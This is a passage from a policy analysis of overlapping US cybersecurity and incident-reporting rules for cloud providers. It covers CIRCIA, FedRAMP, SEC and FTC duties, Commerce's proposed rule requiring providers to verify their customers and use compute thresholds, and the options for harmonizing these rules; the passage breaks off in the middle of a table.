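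Only one of the 25 seats therefore went to a large cloud provider, and GAO kept individual comments confidential, so readers cannot tell which views were Google's. The participants also came from organizations that had chosen to comment on new reporting rules or on harmonization. These organizations are more likely than others to be unhappy with the current rules, and choosing among them at random does not correct for that bias.

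In GAO's March 2026 report, "a few participants" means one or two people, while in its July 2025 report it means two to four. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy whose energy-company clients would benefit from simpler rules, warned against treating the latest panel's views as those of the whole energy sector.

The panels are most useful for specific examples. In the 2026 panel, a few people from finance described reporting one incident to the credit-union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and to the SEC within four business days. Each agency used its own definition of an incident. In 2025, one participant said that as many as seven auditors could ask an organization for the same information. If the auditors did want the same documents, that would be duplication in the strict sense.

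Participants also mentioned benefits. A few told GAO in 2025 that it had been hard to persuade executives to spend money on security before federal rules required it.

### What does the overlap cost?

Nobody seems to have measured what overlapping federal rules cost cloud providers. The available figures are either estimates by companies in other sectors or forecasts by agencies about their own rules.

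A few of the 2025 panelists told GAO that their staff spent upwards of 50% of their time on cybersecurity compliance. In the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), a financial-industry council said that many chief information security officers in its sector spent 30% to more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. The office received 86 responses from 11 sectors and other groups, and it noted that the summary did not represent its own views.

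These figures cover all compliance work, including work that improves security and that a well-run company might do anyway. The same is true of the "tens of millions of dollars" that a few panelists said some organizations were spending. If a provider spends $20 million a year on compliance, perfect harmonization would save it $2 million if a tenth of the work is repetition, or $10 million if half is. The published estimates don't show what share is repetition.

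Agencies' forecasts suggest that most compliance spending goes to things other than reporting. CISA expects its rule, which requires only reports and record-keeping, to cost industry an average of about $400 a year per covered organization. The Transportation Security Administration has proposed a rule that would require most of the companies it covers to run full security programs. The Congressional Research Service puts the expected cost of that rule at $2.14 billion over 10 years for about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, or roughly $730,000 a year each. The comparison is rough because those operators are larger than the average company under CISA's rule, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A cloud provider would probably save more by not having to repeat similar security assessments than by filing fewer incident reports.

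Totals can understate the problem because an hour of an engineer's time is worth much more during an attack. One participant in the September 2025 panel told GAO that companies wanted to respond to incidents "instead of checking boxes". A large provider can give the paperwork to lawyers, but at a small one the same person may have to handle both the paperwork and the attack.

Pearl (2026), in *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, argues that AI-driven compliance has made it less important to fix the inefficiencies of cyber regulation. This is plausible for putting one set of facts into four different forms, but less plausible for deciding whether a breach is material, because the company's executives remain responsible for that decision and investors can sue over it.

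The size of the problem is therefore still uncertain. In its June 2026 report on three Homeland Security rules, the Congressional Research Service found "no clear account of the scope of the problem" and could not say how many facilities would fall under all three. None of those rules is specific to the cloud, and there is even less evidence about cloud providers.

### When separate reports are useful

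Some overlap exists because agencies need different facts. In the invented case, the affected federal agency needs to know which files the intruder copied and which passwords to change. The bank needs an estimate of when its app will work again, and CISA needs to know how the intruder got in so that it can warn other companies. Investors mainly need to know what the incident will cost. A single report answering all these questions would be long, and the provider could not finish it by 3 p.m. on Monday.

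The same agencies might also be worse off with a single definition of an incident. The Congressional Research Service notes that one definition could be too broad for some sectors and too narrow for others, and that terms written for CISA may not fit the SEC's duties to investors. For example, if every agency used FedRAMP's test, an outage that stopped a bank's payments without exposing any data would go unreported. With the SEC's test, a very large provider might not report a breach that ruined a small customer.

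Separate duties can also act as a backup. Microsoft's public filing alerted customers whom no other federal rule clearly required the company to notify. But when reports are scattered among agencies, all of them can be left with incomplete information, as the Congressional Research Service also points out. The backup is most useful when agencies share the reports they receive.

None of this justifies asking providers for the same facts repeatedly. CISA and FedRAMP could both use the same account of when the intruder entered and how the provider responded. Separate paperwork is hardest to justify for the departmental procurement clauses, because departments could rely on a certified provider's FedRAMP package instead.

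## Would customer verification make the fragmentation worse?

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on its 2024 proposal to make providers identify their foreign customers, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. Trade associations told the department that the rule would add another costly set of rules to those cloud providers already follow. Several AI-policy researchers favor verification, but they designed a much narrower scheme for companies renting thousands of chips to train the most advanced AI models. Commerce's rule would cover a student in Berlin renting one small server.

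### The argument that it would

The proposal would give providers another definition to apply. It treats a service as IaaS if customers can run software on it "that is not predefined". In its commentary, Commerce also counted content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, and the systems that look up internet addresses. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, replied that customers cannot run their own software on these services. Commerce could therefore classify a firm as an IaaS provider when nobody else does. Commerce's low estimate was that the rule would cover 25 providers, but the census category that the coalition thought closest contains more than 17,000 firms.

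Commerce estimated that one identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition compared this with a 2022 survey in which global banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. The comparison is weak because Fenergo, the company behind the survey, sells software for such reviews, and a review that lasts months probably concerns a large corporate client rather than someone renting a server with a credit card.

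The coalition has a stronger case about the number of checks. Commerce assumed each provider would open 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. Even at Commerce's price of $39 a check, a provider with 100,000 sign-ups a year would pay $3.9 million to check them all, compared with $39,000 for 1,000 checks. It might have to check nearly all of them, because it can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would also need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the system.

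Providers would then have to protect the information they collected. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2024) warned that a company that holds information longer than necessary becomes "a target for malicious activity". *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) counted sixteen states with comprehensive consumer-privacy laws and predicted conflicts with many of their requirements, but did not name a state provision that a provider would have to violate.

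The companies also expected to lose foreign business. Amazon told Commerce that the rule risked "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). BSA said that a customer who has to wait for an identity check can open an account with a foreign provider at once. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the rule would help European politicians who want to keep European data away from American providers. These fears are plausible, but none of the coalition, CCIA, BSA or the Chamber estimated how many customers would leave.

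If the checks did little to stop attackers, even a little extra paperwork would be hard to justify. The coalition cites a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which concluded in 2023 that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. But the committee acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the trade-offs, so its conclusion is an informed opinion.

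The industry was open to some verification. BSA wrote that know-your-customer rules "can play an important role" if they focus on the most capable AI models. Microsoft asked Commerce to drop "burdensome and ineffective" data collection and keep targeted checks (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

### The argument that it would not

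The five main regimes require a provider to disclose how secure it is and what went wrong after a break-in. None requires it to say who its customers are, so customer verification would not duplicate the information they already collect.

In *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gives an example of what they can miss. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Amazon's cloud to reach Nvidia chips it could not buy directly. Reuters journalists discovered this only because they read Chinese procurement documents. Such cases inside the United States may be a small part of the problem. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

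Egan and Heim (2023) made the most detailed early proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate the number of calculations a customer has run from its bill. When a customer approached a set total, the provider would check the company's registration, directors and beneficial owners, and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would report customers that matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Commerce would run the scheme, and providers would not need to look at customers' code or data.

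Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, a leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have qualified, and the companies behind them would already have given most of the ownership details to their banks. But they expected the computing needed for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so they wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. At that pace, the largest training runs would now use roughly nine to eighty times as much computing as in October 2023, and a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would cover many more customers.

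A later paper, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), compared cloud providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. The scheme was meant to complement existing rules and would rely largely on information providers already have.

This argument is strong for identity checks but weaker for some of the duties researchers want to add to them. Heim and colleagues also want providers to help protect AI models and personal data from theft, which FedRAMP and the FTC already partly address. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators inspect providers' usage logs and system configurations as well as their customer records. A FedRAMP assessor may already have examined the same configurations.

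### Six duties compared

The table compares the 2024 identification program with existing duties. It includes reports of suspicious use because Commerce asked for comments on requiring them (Slack, Duffy and colleagues, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*).

| Duty | Closest existing or pending duties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity collection | Sanctions screening; Justice Department checks on parties that might reach sensitive data | Adds a duty for most customers; some overlap on names and locations |
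| Ownership checks | Sanctions, Justice Department and chip rules | Overlaps, with different tests |
| Record keeping | FTC pressure to delete unneeded data; CISA's pending rule on keeping incident records | Conflicts with the FTC's approach, in the weaker sense |
| Reports of suspicious use | Sanctions reports; privacy law limiting disclosure to the government | Adds a report; could conflict with the privacy law |
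| Breach of the identity records | CISA's pending rule, SEC disclosure, FTC cases, state notification laws | Overlaps; would duplicate if Commerce also required a notice |
| Audits | FedRAMP assessments, Justice Department audits, FTC orders | Adds a check of identity work; duplicates some security tests |

An ownership check that satisfies one rule may not satisfy another, even where the rules overlap. The sanctions rules add listed owners' shares together, so a provider must refuse a firm if one listed person owns 31% and another owns 20%. A form written for Commerce's 25% test would cover the first owner but could miss the second. Commerce has also written a 50% test for companies owned by parties on its own export lists, but suspended it for a year in November 2025 during trade talks with China. As of August 2026, the suspension was due to end on November 9, according to Parker Poe's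 *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026).

Reports to the government could produce the hardest conflict. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law, generally prohibits cloud providers from giving customers' records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. BSA pointed out that the proposed reports on AI training would contain names, payment details and internet addresses, which the Act protects. Commerce cannot override a statute by regulation, so a provider might have been unable to comply with both the Act and the regulation.

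But the Act has exceptions, including one for customer consent. BSA suggested that foreign customers report their own large training runs and that providers check only that they had done so. The identification program mostly avoids the problem because the provider keeps the records until investigators ask for them, which they can do with a subpoena.

Existing or pending rules would cover theft of the identity records. A large provider would have to tell CISA once the CIRCIA rule took effect, and might have to tell investors. The proposal does not appear to require a separate notice to Commerce. The Justice Department's rule to keep Americans' data from countries of concern doesn't stop an American company from collecting such data, so CCIA's further claim that the collection is inconsistent with the department's effort is too strong. But a provider that gathered identifiers on more than 100,000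 Americans while working out which customers were foreign might need extra security before a Chinese contractor could maintain the database.

Audits would be partly new, because FedRAMP assessors don't sample customer files to see whether staff checked passports. Testing who can log in to the identity database is more familiar, and Commerce could accept an existing assessment of those controls. BSA wanted to go further and drop the yearly certification, so providers would contact Commerce only after significantly changing their programs.

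### When the customer is the intruder

Suppose a customer rents a server under a false name, then exploits a flaw in the provider's control software to get into other customers' servers. Under the pending rule, the provider's report to CISA would include information that might identify the attacker, such as the account name, the payment card and the internet addresses used. If Commerce also required notice of suspicious customers, the provider would have to report the same details to both agencies.

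The two reports would also have different legal protections. CIRCIA limits how a report can be used against the company that filed it, but a notice to Commerce would lack those limits unless Congress or Commerce provided something similar. If the notice revealed that an employee had skipped the identity check, Commerce could use it to seek a fine, so lawyers would have good reason to keep the notice as brief as possible. The proposed maximum fine, before adjustment for inflation, is $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

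If the same customer attacks a hospital instead, only the hospital is likely to have an incident to report to CISA, and it may know only that the attack came from one of the provider's internet addresses. The provider's customer verification records could link that address to a payment card, an email account and a history of logins, which the hospital could not have supplied. Investigators could use these records even if the customer gave a false name.

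### Identity records and the FTC

The proposal would require providers to keep identity records for at least two years after an account closes, which would be in tension with the FTC's position on old data in the Blackbaud case. BSA cited similar advice from NIST, which is part of Commerce, and asked for a 90-day limit on retention.

Suppose a freelance developer opens an account in January 2028 and closes it in June 2030. Under Commerce's rule, the provider must keep the identity records for "at least two years" after that, until June 2032. If the provider deletes them then, it has obeyed Commerce, and the FTC would struggle to argue that it had no reason to keep them for so long. If it still has a scan of the developer's passport in 2036, it can't easily use Commerce's rule to justify that. But the rule sets no maximum, so a cautious provider may never delete anything. Commerce could remove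 most of the tension between the two agencies' requirements by setting a deletion date and letting providers keep a note that they had checked a passport instead of a copy of it.

BSA's 90 days looks too short, because the Blackbaud intruder stayed undetected for about three months. An attacker who rented a server to start a similar intrusion and closed the account the next day might have been impossible for investigators to trace by the time anyone noticed.

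European law is harder to satisfy. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a duty under American law is not automatically a valid reason to keep someone's personal data. A provider could comply with Commerce's rule and still have to justify keeping those records to a European regulator.

### Two tests inside one department

The identification program would not add a new agency for providers that already deal with export controls. BIS would run both, according to Slack and colleagues, but with different tests. The 2024 proposal's test is whether a customer or any of its beneficial owners is foreign, while the November 2026 chip rule's test is where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

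The table applies both tests to customers of an American provider. Two thousand H100 chips are well above the chip rule's threshold. The last column assumes the provider knows who the customer is and no exception applies.

| Customer | Identity check under the 2024 proposal? | License under the November 2026 rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer in Berlin renting one small server | Yes | No |
| French company renting 2,000 H100s in Norway | Yes | No |
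| Shenzhen company renting 2,000 H100s in Virginia | Yes | Apparently not, because the chips stay in the United States |
| Shenzhen company renting 2,000 H100s in Norway | Yes | Yes |
| Delaware subsidiary of a Shenzhen company renting 2,000 H100s in Norway; all its beneficial owners live in California | No, once the provider has confirmed this | Yes |

The Delaware subsidiary is the hardest case. The provider could correctly conclude that everyone involved was a US person, stop checking, and then serve the subsidiary without the required license. A provider that Commerce had exempted from identity checks because of its good anti-abuse program could make a similar mistake, since it would still have to find out where the customer's ultimate parent was based.

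The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 according to Wise, could add another test, based on remote access by any foreign person. One questionnaire could cover all these tests by asking where the customer and its owners are located, what share each owner holds, and where the ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS could design the questionnaire without waiting for Congress.

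### Design choices that decide the answer

A compute threshold would do the most to limit the number of customers affected. But it would also exempt a criminal who attacks a hospital from one rented server, the kind of abuse the 2021 executive order was supposed to address. A threshold therefore suits the narrower purpose of monitoring advanced AI. In a joint letter published by CCIA (2024), eleven trade associations asked Commerce to handle AI reporting separately from the identity checks. The industry complains about fragmentation, but a single combined rule would burden small hosting companies with questions about AI training that concern very few of their customers.

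The reporting threshold would have to fit the one BIS already uses. Voci proposed reports only when a foreign customer used about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations on controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. That would take about 13,000 H100s running at full theoretical 16-bit speed for 90 days. The chip rule applies above 758 H100s. A Chinese company renting 5,000 H100s in Norway would therefore be far above Commerce's threshold for the chip rule but far below its threshold for reports.

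Customers can also stay below a threshold by dividing their work among providers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers began breaking up their deposits in the same way. Egan and Heim wanted providers to exchange information about such customers, but warned that antitrust law might restrict what competitors can share. A government office that received reports from all providers could add up each customer's total, which is a practical reason for having one reporting channel.

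The effect also depends on how closely providers must watch their customers. Providers can count chip-hours using information from ordinary bills. Monitoring what people ask a running AI model is much more intrusive, and *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that it creates sharper privacy problems than monitoring training does. A rule requiring providers to monitor these requests would be more likely to conflict with privacy law and with the contracts that limit providers' access to customers' data.

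Commerce would need enough staff to answer questions and enforce the rule. The coalition says the department expected to need two full-time employees to monitor compliance. The Treasury office that enforces banks' know-your-customer rules had 350 staff in its 2024 budget request, though it oversees a far larger industry. Egan and Heim note that banks largely ignored an early reporting law until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. If Commerce cannot enforce verification, careful providers will bear the cost while careless ones keep renting to anyone.

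Shared definitions and a single reporting channel would remove most of the avoidable repetition. Commerce could use the same ownership questions for sanctions, chip exports and identity checks, and accept the customer details in a CISA report instead of asking for them again. Providers would still have to check identities, which would be new work. If Commerce finalized the 2024 text unchanged alongside the November chip rule, providers would have to run two different tests on many of the same customers for the same bureau.

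## Can the rules be aligned without moving them to one agency?

Agencies can make their separate rules easier to follow together without moving any regulator's powers to another agency. They have four main tools, each of which removes a different kind of repetition: common definitions and forms, a single place to file, reciprocity, and a common list of security requirements from which each agency chooses.

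### Common definitions and forms

A common definition of "cyber incident" would let a provider decide once whether a break-in is reportable, instead of applying several tests to the same facts as it must now. According to BSA's *The National Cyber Strategy*, the term has a slightly different meaning under CIRCIA than at the SEC, the FTC or the Transportation Security Administration.

In its September 2023 report, the Department of Homeland Security recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, with model deadlines and triggers. It also asked Congress to change laws that hindered streamlining, as Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) explains. But as of May 2026, the department had reported no progress on the recommendations, according to GAO.

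The department's own agencies differ on whether to align their rules with CISA's. The Coast Guard's January 2025 rule for ships and ports did not adopt CIRCIA's proposed definition, and it sends reports to the National Response Center instead of CISA. The Coast Guard told critics that its reports served "complementary but distinct operational purposes". The Transportation Security Administration's proposed rule for pipelines and railroads would follow CISA's definitions and send cyber reports to CISA. An agency can therefore choose to align its rule without a new law.

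A common form can help even where definitions differ. It could begin with facts that several agencies need, such as when the intruder entered and which systems were affected, and end with questions specific to each agency.

CISA made a small improvement in November 2026 by updating its own incident form, partly to cut duplicate questions (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Designing one form for several agencies would be much harder, because each would have to drop or reword some of its questions.

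### A single place to file

In 2023, the government counted 13 federal forms and 10 websites that companies had to use to report incidents. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) reports that only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accepted another agency's form. With a single portal, a company would submit one report, which would go to every agency entitled to see it. The Congressional Research Service suggests building on CISA's existing reporting system, although agencies would first need compatible software and data-sharing agreements.

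A portal would reduce data entry more than analysis, because the provider would still have to apply each agency's test. It would also have to accept reports in stages, since a first notice to FedRAMP may be due within an hour, while CISA asks for details that can take days to establish.

Industry groups worry that an attacker could break into the portal and steal many companies' reports at once. The Congressional Research Service answers that a company's cyber risk exists whether or not the company reports it. That is only partly reassuring, because a thief who steals the report learns where the weakness is. Its better answer is that agencies already hold a lot of sensitive corporate information, and it is not clear that they would be unable to protect these reports.

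Companies could also lose some legal protection by filing only once. CIRCIA limits the use of a report against the company that filed it, but that limit does not apply to an agency that accepts CISA reports in place of its own. If the SEC or a bank regulator accepted them, providers would have less paperwork but more reason to be guarded in what they wrote.

### CIRCIA's exception for similar reports

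Reciprocity goes further than a shared form, because one agency relies on what another has already received or checked. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy, gives the example of multi-factor authentication. Two regulators harmonize their rules when they agree on which login methods are acceptable. They have reciprocity when one regulator finds that a company uses those methods properly and the other accepts the finding without checking again.

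CIRCIA allows a form of reciprocity for incident reports. A company that reports to another federal agency does not have to report to CISA if three conditions hold:

1. **Content.** The other report contains substantially similar information.
2. **Timing.** The company has to file it within a substantially similar time. Under CISA's 2024 proposal, this means early enough for the other agency to pass the report on by CISA's deadline.
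3. **Agreement.** CISA and the other agency have a formal agreement and a way to share the reports.

CISA planned to list these agreements on its website, and each company would have to confirm that one covered its report. No agreement appears to be in force yet. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that agencies had not established agreements for all the relevant sectors, and it did not name any existing ones. According to GAO, CISA has said it will explore a single report with the financial sector.

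The table tests existing reports against the first two conditions, using the earlier break-in, for which CISA's deadline would be Thursday at noon.

| Report | Timing | Content | Could it replace a report to CISA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K | Fails: due six days after CISA's deadline | Fails: effect on the business, with few technical details | Not realistically |
| FedRAMP incident report | Passes here, but FedRAMP sets no time limit for evaluating an incident | Partly passes: timeline, effects and recovery, but not the attacker's methods or the provider's defenses | Yes, with more questions and a final deadline, for incidents affecting federal data |
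| Bank's notice to its regulator | Passes here: due 30 hours before CISA's deadline | Fails: a short phone call is enough | Only with a fuller form, and it would replace the bank's report, not the provider's |
| Provider's notice to a bank | Passes here: due as soon as possible | Fails: no set content | No, because it goes to a bank and not a federal agency |

The SEC could pass the content test only by making companies publish the technical details it deliberately let them leave out. Some people in Congress already think the SEC requires too much disclosure. Representative Mark Green and an industry witness argued that adversaries closely watch the filings and exploit them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Regulatory Reset?* (2025).

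FedRAMP is the best candidate for a reporting agreement with CISA. Its incident reports already go to a federal program, and CISA could ask for the missing technical details in an attachment. But the agreement would help a provider only when a break-in affected federal data, and the provider would need to know that quickly. If the intruder copied only a hospital's records, the provider would still have to report to CISA.

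Representative Andrew Garbarino, a critic of CISA's strict standard, asked CISA to apply the exception more flexibly. A looser standard would still take time to produce results because CISA would have to negotiate with one agency after another. The Congressional Research Service warns that these negotiations could leave the burden largely unchanged for years.

### How often agencies reuse FedRAMP assessments

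FedRAMP has the longest record of reciprocity in cloud regulation, since agencies have reused its security assessments for more than a decade. At the 24 large agencies GAO surveyed in 2019, FedRAMP authorizations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019. GAO later found that they had grown by about another 60% by April 2023, to nearly 1,500.

FedRAMP had approved only about 350 services by late 2024. If few services had left the program, at least three-quarters of those authorizations must have reused an existing assessment. This is good evidence that reciprocity can work on a large scale.

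However, 15 of the 24 agencies told GAO in 2019 that they did not always use FedRAMP, and one was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through it. The totals do not show how many extra documents an agency requested before accepting an assessment. Without current reuse figures from FedRAMP, it is hard to tell whether the presumption of adequacy has changed this.

FedRAMP had an advantage that other forms of reciprocity may lack. The agencies were all customers asking roughly the same question, whether a service was secure enough for their data, and each could still refuse to use the service. A bank examiner who accepted a FedRAMP assessment would learn about login controls and software flaws, but might still need to ask how quickly the provider could restore a bank's payments.

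The Defense Department has already extended the idea to private firms by letting defense contractors meet its cloud-security requirements with FedRAMP-approved infrastructure. In 2023 the National Cyber Director's office asked the public what would have to change before FedRAMP certification could satisfy other agencies' rules too.

### The industry's "menu"

BSA, whose members include large software companies, wants agencies to choose their security requirements from a common menu. Henry Young, the trade group's policy director, set out the process in five steps:

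1. Every regulator matches each of its requirements to a category in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing cyber risk.
2. NIST checks the matches, and OMB publishes a combined map showing overlaps, conflicts and gaps.
3. The National Cyber Director's office and OMB hold a public rulemaking to decide which requirements to keep, change or drop.
4. OMB tells regulators to revise their existing rules accordingly and to take future requirements only from the menu.
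5. Regulators can propose changes to the menu through a public process.

An agency could choose strict login rules for a payment system and lighter ones for a public website, but it would have to use the same wording as other agencies. Providers could then prepare evidence once for each rule instead of separately for each regulator.

Banks already have something similar to the first two steps. The Cyber Risk Institute's Profile matches financial regulations to the NIST framework, which helps banks and their examiners use the same terms. No agency had to rewrite its rules for the Profile. Rewriting rules would be the hard part of BSA's plan, because GAO's 117 regulations come from 37 agencies, and many would need a new rulemaking after the menu was finished.

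The plan also needs someone with the power to enforce it. *CYBER UPDATE*, a June 2024 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that Microsoft asked the National Cyber Director's office to create a single framework and seek a law requiring all regulators, including independent ones, to use it. Without such a law, an agency might stop following the menu once it disagreed with an item.

### The National Cyber Director's record

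The National Cyber Director's office has been working to harmonize the rules since 2023, but it has mainly produced information and changed little. Its August 2023 request for comments excluded incident reporting, which it left to the Department of Homeland Security's council, so the 86 responses mainly concerned security requirements and audits.

The office had a separate set of questions for cloud providers. It observed that regulators typically place duties on the providers' customers, who pass them on through contracts, rather than regulating the providers directly. It asked for examples of conflicting duties and what they cost. The June 2024 summary reports broad agreement that inconsistent rules harmed security and raised costs, but the responses came mostly from companies and trade associations with an interest in simpler rules.

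The office then began to design a reciprocity pilot for one part of a critical-infrastructure sector. It expected to finish in 2025, but no results appear to have come out. Other efforts stalled at about the same time:

- A forum where independent and executive-branch regulators discussed cybersecurity has been inactive since late 2024.
- An April 2024 presidential memorandum told Homeland Security to produce a harmonization plan by April 2025. The executive branch paused that work in March 2025 while it reviewed the memorandum, and the review was still going on in June 2026.
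- CISA expected to finish the CIRCIA rule in May 2026, then in September, and missed both dates.

In March 2026 the White House promised in a new national cyber strategy to streamline regulation. GAO found no implementation plan for the strategy as of July, and the White House does not appear to have released one since. Without one, it is unclear which agencies must do what, or by when. The National Cyber Director's office did not answer the questions GAO sent it in September 2025 and June 2026, or comment on GAO's draft report.

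Sean Cairncross, the current director, was more optimistic in September 2026. He said CIRCIA would harmonize incident reporting, Federal News Network reported. GAO reported that some companies on its September 2025 panel also hoped the CIRCIA rule would help streamline other rules. The rule could harmonize reporting if its final version has a generous exception and CISA signs agreements with the main regulators. Without those agreements, it would add another report.

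### Separate laws, deadlines and purposes

Congress set CISA's 72-hour deadline by statute. The SEC, the bank regulators and FedRAMP set the other main deadlines in their own rules, so each could adopt 72 hours without an act of Congress.

Even with the same deadlines, the reports might not be interchangeable, because the statutes give agencies different purposes. A confidential report to CISA, for example, does not inform investors. Healey argues that governments should decide what action each report should support before setting its deadline and questions. By that reasoning, an agency that cannot name such an action has a weak case for keeping its reporting requirement.

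In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Congressional Research Service therefore suggests that Congress may need to spell out any new powers to harmonize rules.

### What presidential control changes for the SEC and the FTC

The National Cyber Director's office used to have little influence over independent commissions, and its leaders told the Senate that a new law would help bring those commissions "to the table". President Trump has since gained much of that influence without a new law.

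In February 2025, Executive Order 14215 ended the SEC's and the FTC's exemption from White House review. It also requires both agencies to consult the White House on their priorities and makes the legal views of the president and the attorney general binding on their staff. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, an FTC commissioner who ignores the order risks dismissal, and an SEC commissioner probably does too.

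A president could press the SEC to adopt CISA's definition of an incident, or press the FTC to accept a CISA report from a company under an FTC order. The commissions would still have to follow their usual procedures. To change its 2023 disclosure rule, for example, the SEC would need to propose a new one, consider public comments, vote, and give reasons that could survive a lawsuit.

Bank rules are harder for the White House to control. The order covers the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks, though not its monetary policy, but the Supreme Court has preserved the Fed leaders' protection from dismissal. The Fed is one of the three regulators that issued the 36-hour rule, so the White House might get the other two to change their versions while the Fed keeps its own, which would create a new inconsistency for banks.

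Alignment achieved this way may not last, because the next president could have different priorities. A statute would bind both the commissions and the White House until Congress changed it.

### The options before Congress

The Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2025 as S. 1875, would create a Harmonization Committee led by the National Cyber Director. The committee would write baseline requirements for all sectors and additional ones for particular sectors. Agencies would consult it about new rules, and three to five agencies would pilot the approach. Mondaq's *Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* highlights the bill's use of reciprocity between regulators that hold a company to similar standards.

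The bill is weaker than its name suggests, because an agency could issue a rule that departs from the committee's advice after hearing it. Both agencies and companies could also decline to join the pilot. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill would not directly fix inconsistencies among existing rules, which providers complain about now. If Congress does not pass the bill before early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

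The Congressional Research Service lists several other options for Congress. Congress could write one definition of a reportable incident and one reporting deadline into law for all agencies. It could define "substantially similar" itself, so that CISA could not interpret the exception too narrowly, or require agencies to accept reports through a single portal. It could also make the committee's guidance binding, or wait for the final CIRCIA rule and see how much it solves. Waiting a few months makes sense for incident reports, because the rule is already at the White House. But waiting would do nothing about repeated security assessments, which the rule does not cover.

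### When a common rule is a worse rule

Some differences between rules reflect differences between industries. The Coast Guard designed its rule to fit international shipping standards, which matter little to a bank. The Medical Imaging and Technology Alliance told the National Cyber Director's office that requirements suited to some industries could add costs if regulators applied them to all.

A careless compromise could delay incident reports, including those from cloud providers. If every agency adopted CISA's 72-hour deadline, a bank would have 72 hours instead of 36 to tell its regulator about an outage. A provider with a Class D certification could take three days to report a serious breach of federal data, instead of fifteen minutes after rating it.

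The National Cyber Director's office proposed a common baseline that sector regulators could exceed. This protects stricter rules but also lets differences return, so it works best when an agency must explain why the baseline is not enough. FedRAMP already requires an agency to find a demonstrable need before asking a certified provider for more.

Harmonization could also become a way to remove rules. Companies are more likely to accept aligning two deadlines at the later one than at the earlier one, and the March 2026 strategy pairs streamlining with cutting burdens. Shared forms and reciprocity are safer because they can reduce paperwork without lowering the standard.

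### Which tools suit customer verification?

A shared ownership questionnaire would help most. A provider could run the sanctions, export-control and identity tests on the same record, so the agencies would not need to merge the tests. BIS could start with its own two rules, but the Treasury and the Justice Department would have to agree to use the same questions.

Reciprocity would partly align the rules. Commerce could accept a FedRAMP assessment of how a provider protects its identity records, but only if the assessment covered the system that holds them. CIRCIA's exception would not help, because it applies to incident reports, not identity checks.

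Providers could also rely on each other's checks. Banking rules let a bank rely on an identity check by another federally regulated financial institution if doing so is reasonable and a contract requires the other institution to certify its work every year. Commerce could write a similar provision, so that a company renting from three providers would not have to prove its identity three times. But cloud providers do not have bank examiners checking the quality of their work, and one careless check could let a customer with a false identity into several clouds.

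A menu would be useful for verifying individuals. NIST's digital identity guidelines already set levels of proof for a person's identity, so Commerce could require a stronger level for someone renting thousands of chips than for a student renting one small server. The guidelines do not cover how to verify who owns a company, so Commerce would need separate requirements for that.

A single portal would help least, because the 2024 proposal leaves identity records with providers. Gathering the records in one federal database would create a new target for thieves, and providers would still have to do every check.

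## Would a single lead agency reduce the overlap?

People who call for a "lead agency" can mean different things. GAO already describes the National Cyber Director's office as the lead agency for harmonizing cybersecurity rules, a role based on federal law and an April 2024 national security memorandum. But cloud providers do not send reports to that office, and it cannot order the SEC or a bank regulator to change a form.

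### Coordinator, front door or binding overseer

A *coordinator* brings agencies together and proposes common rules, but cannot make anyone adopt them. A *front door* receives companies' reports and passes them to the agencies entitled to see them. A *binding overseer* can require other agencies to use its definitions, accept its findings or drop a requirement.

| Kind of lead | Law it would need | Duplication it would remove | What would remain |
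|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | None, to convene willing agencies; a statute to guarantee it a formal role | None directly, though it might prevent new inconsistencies | Every existing report and assessment |
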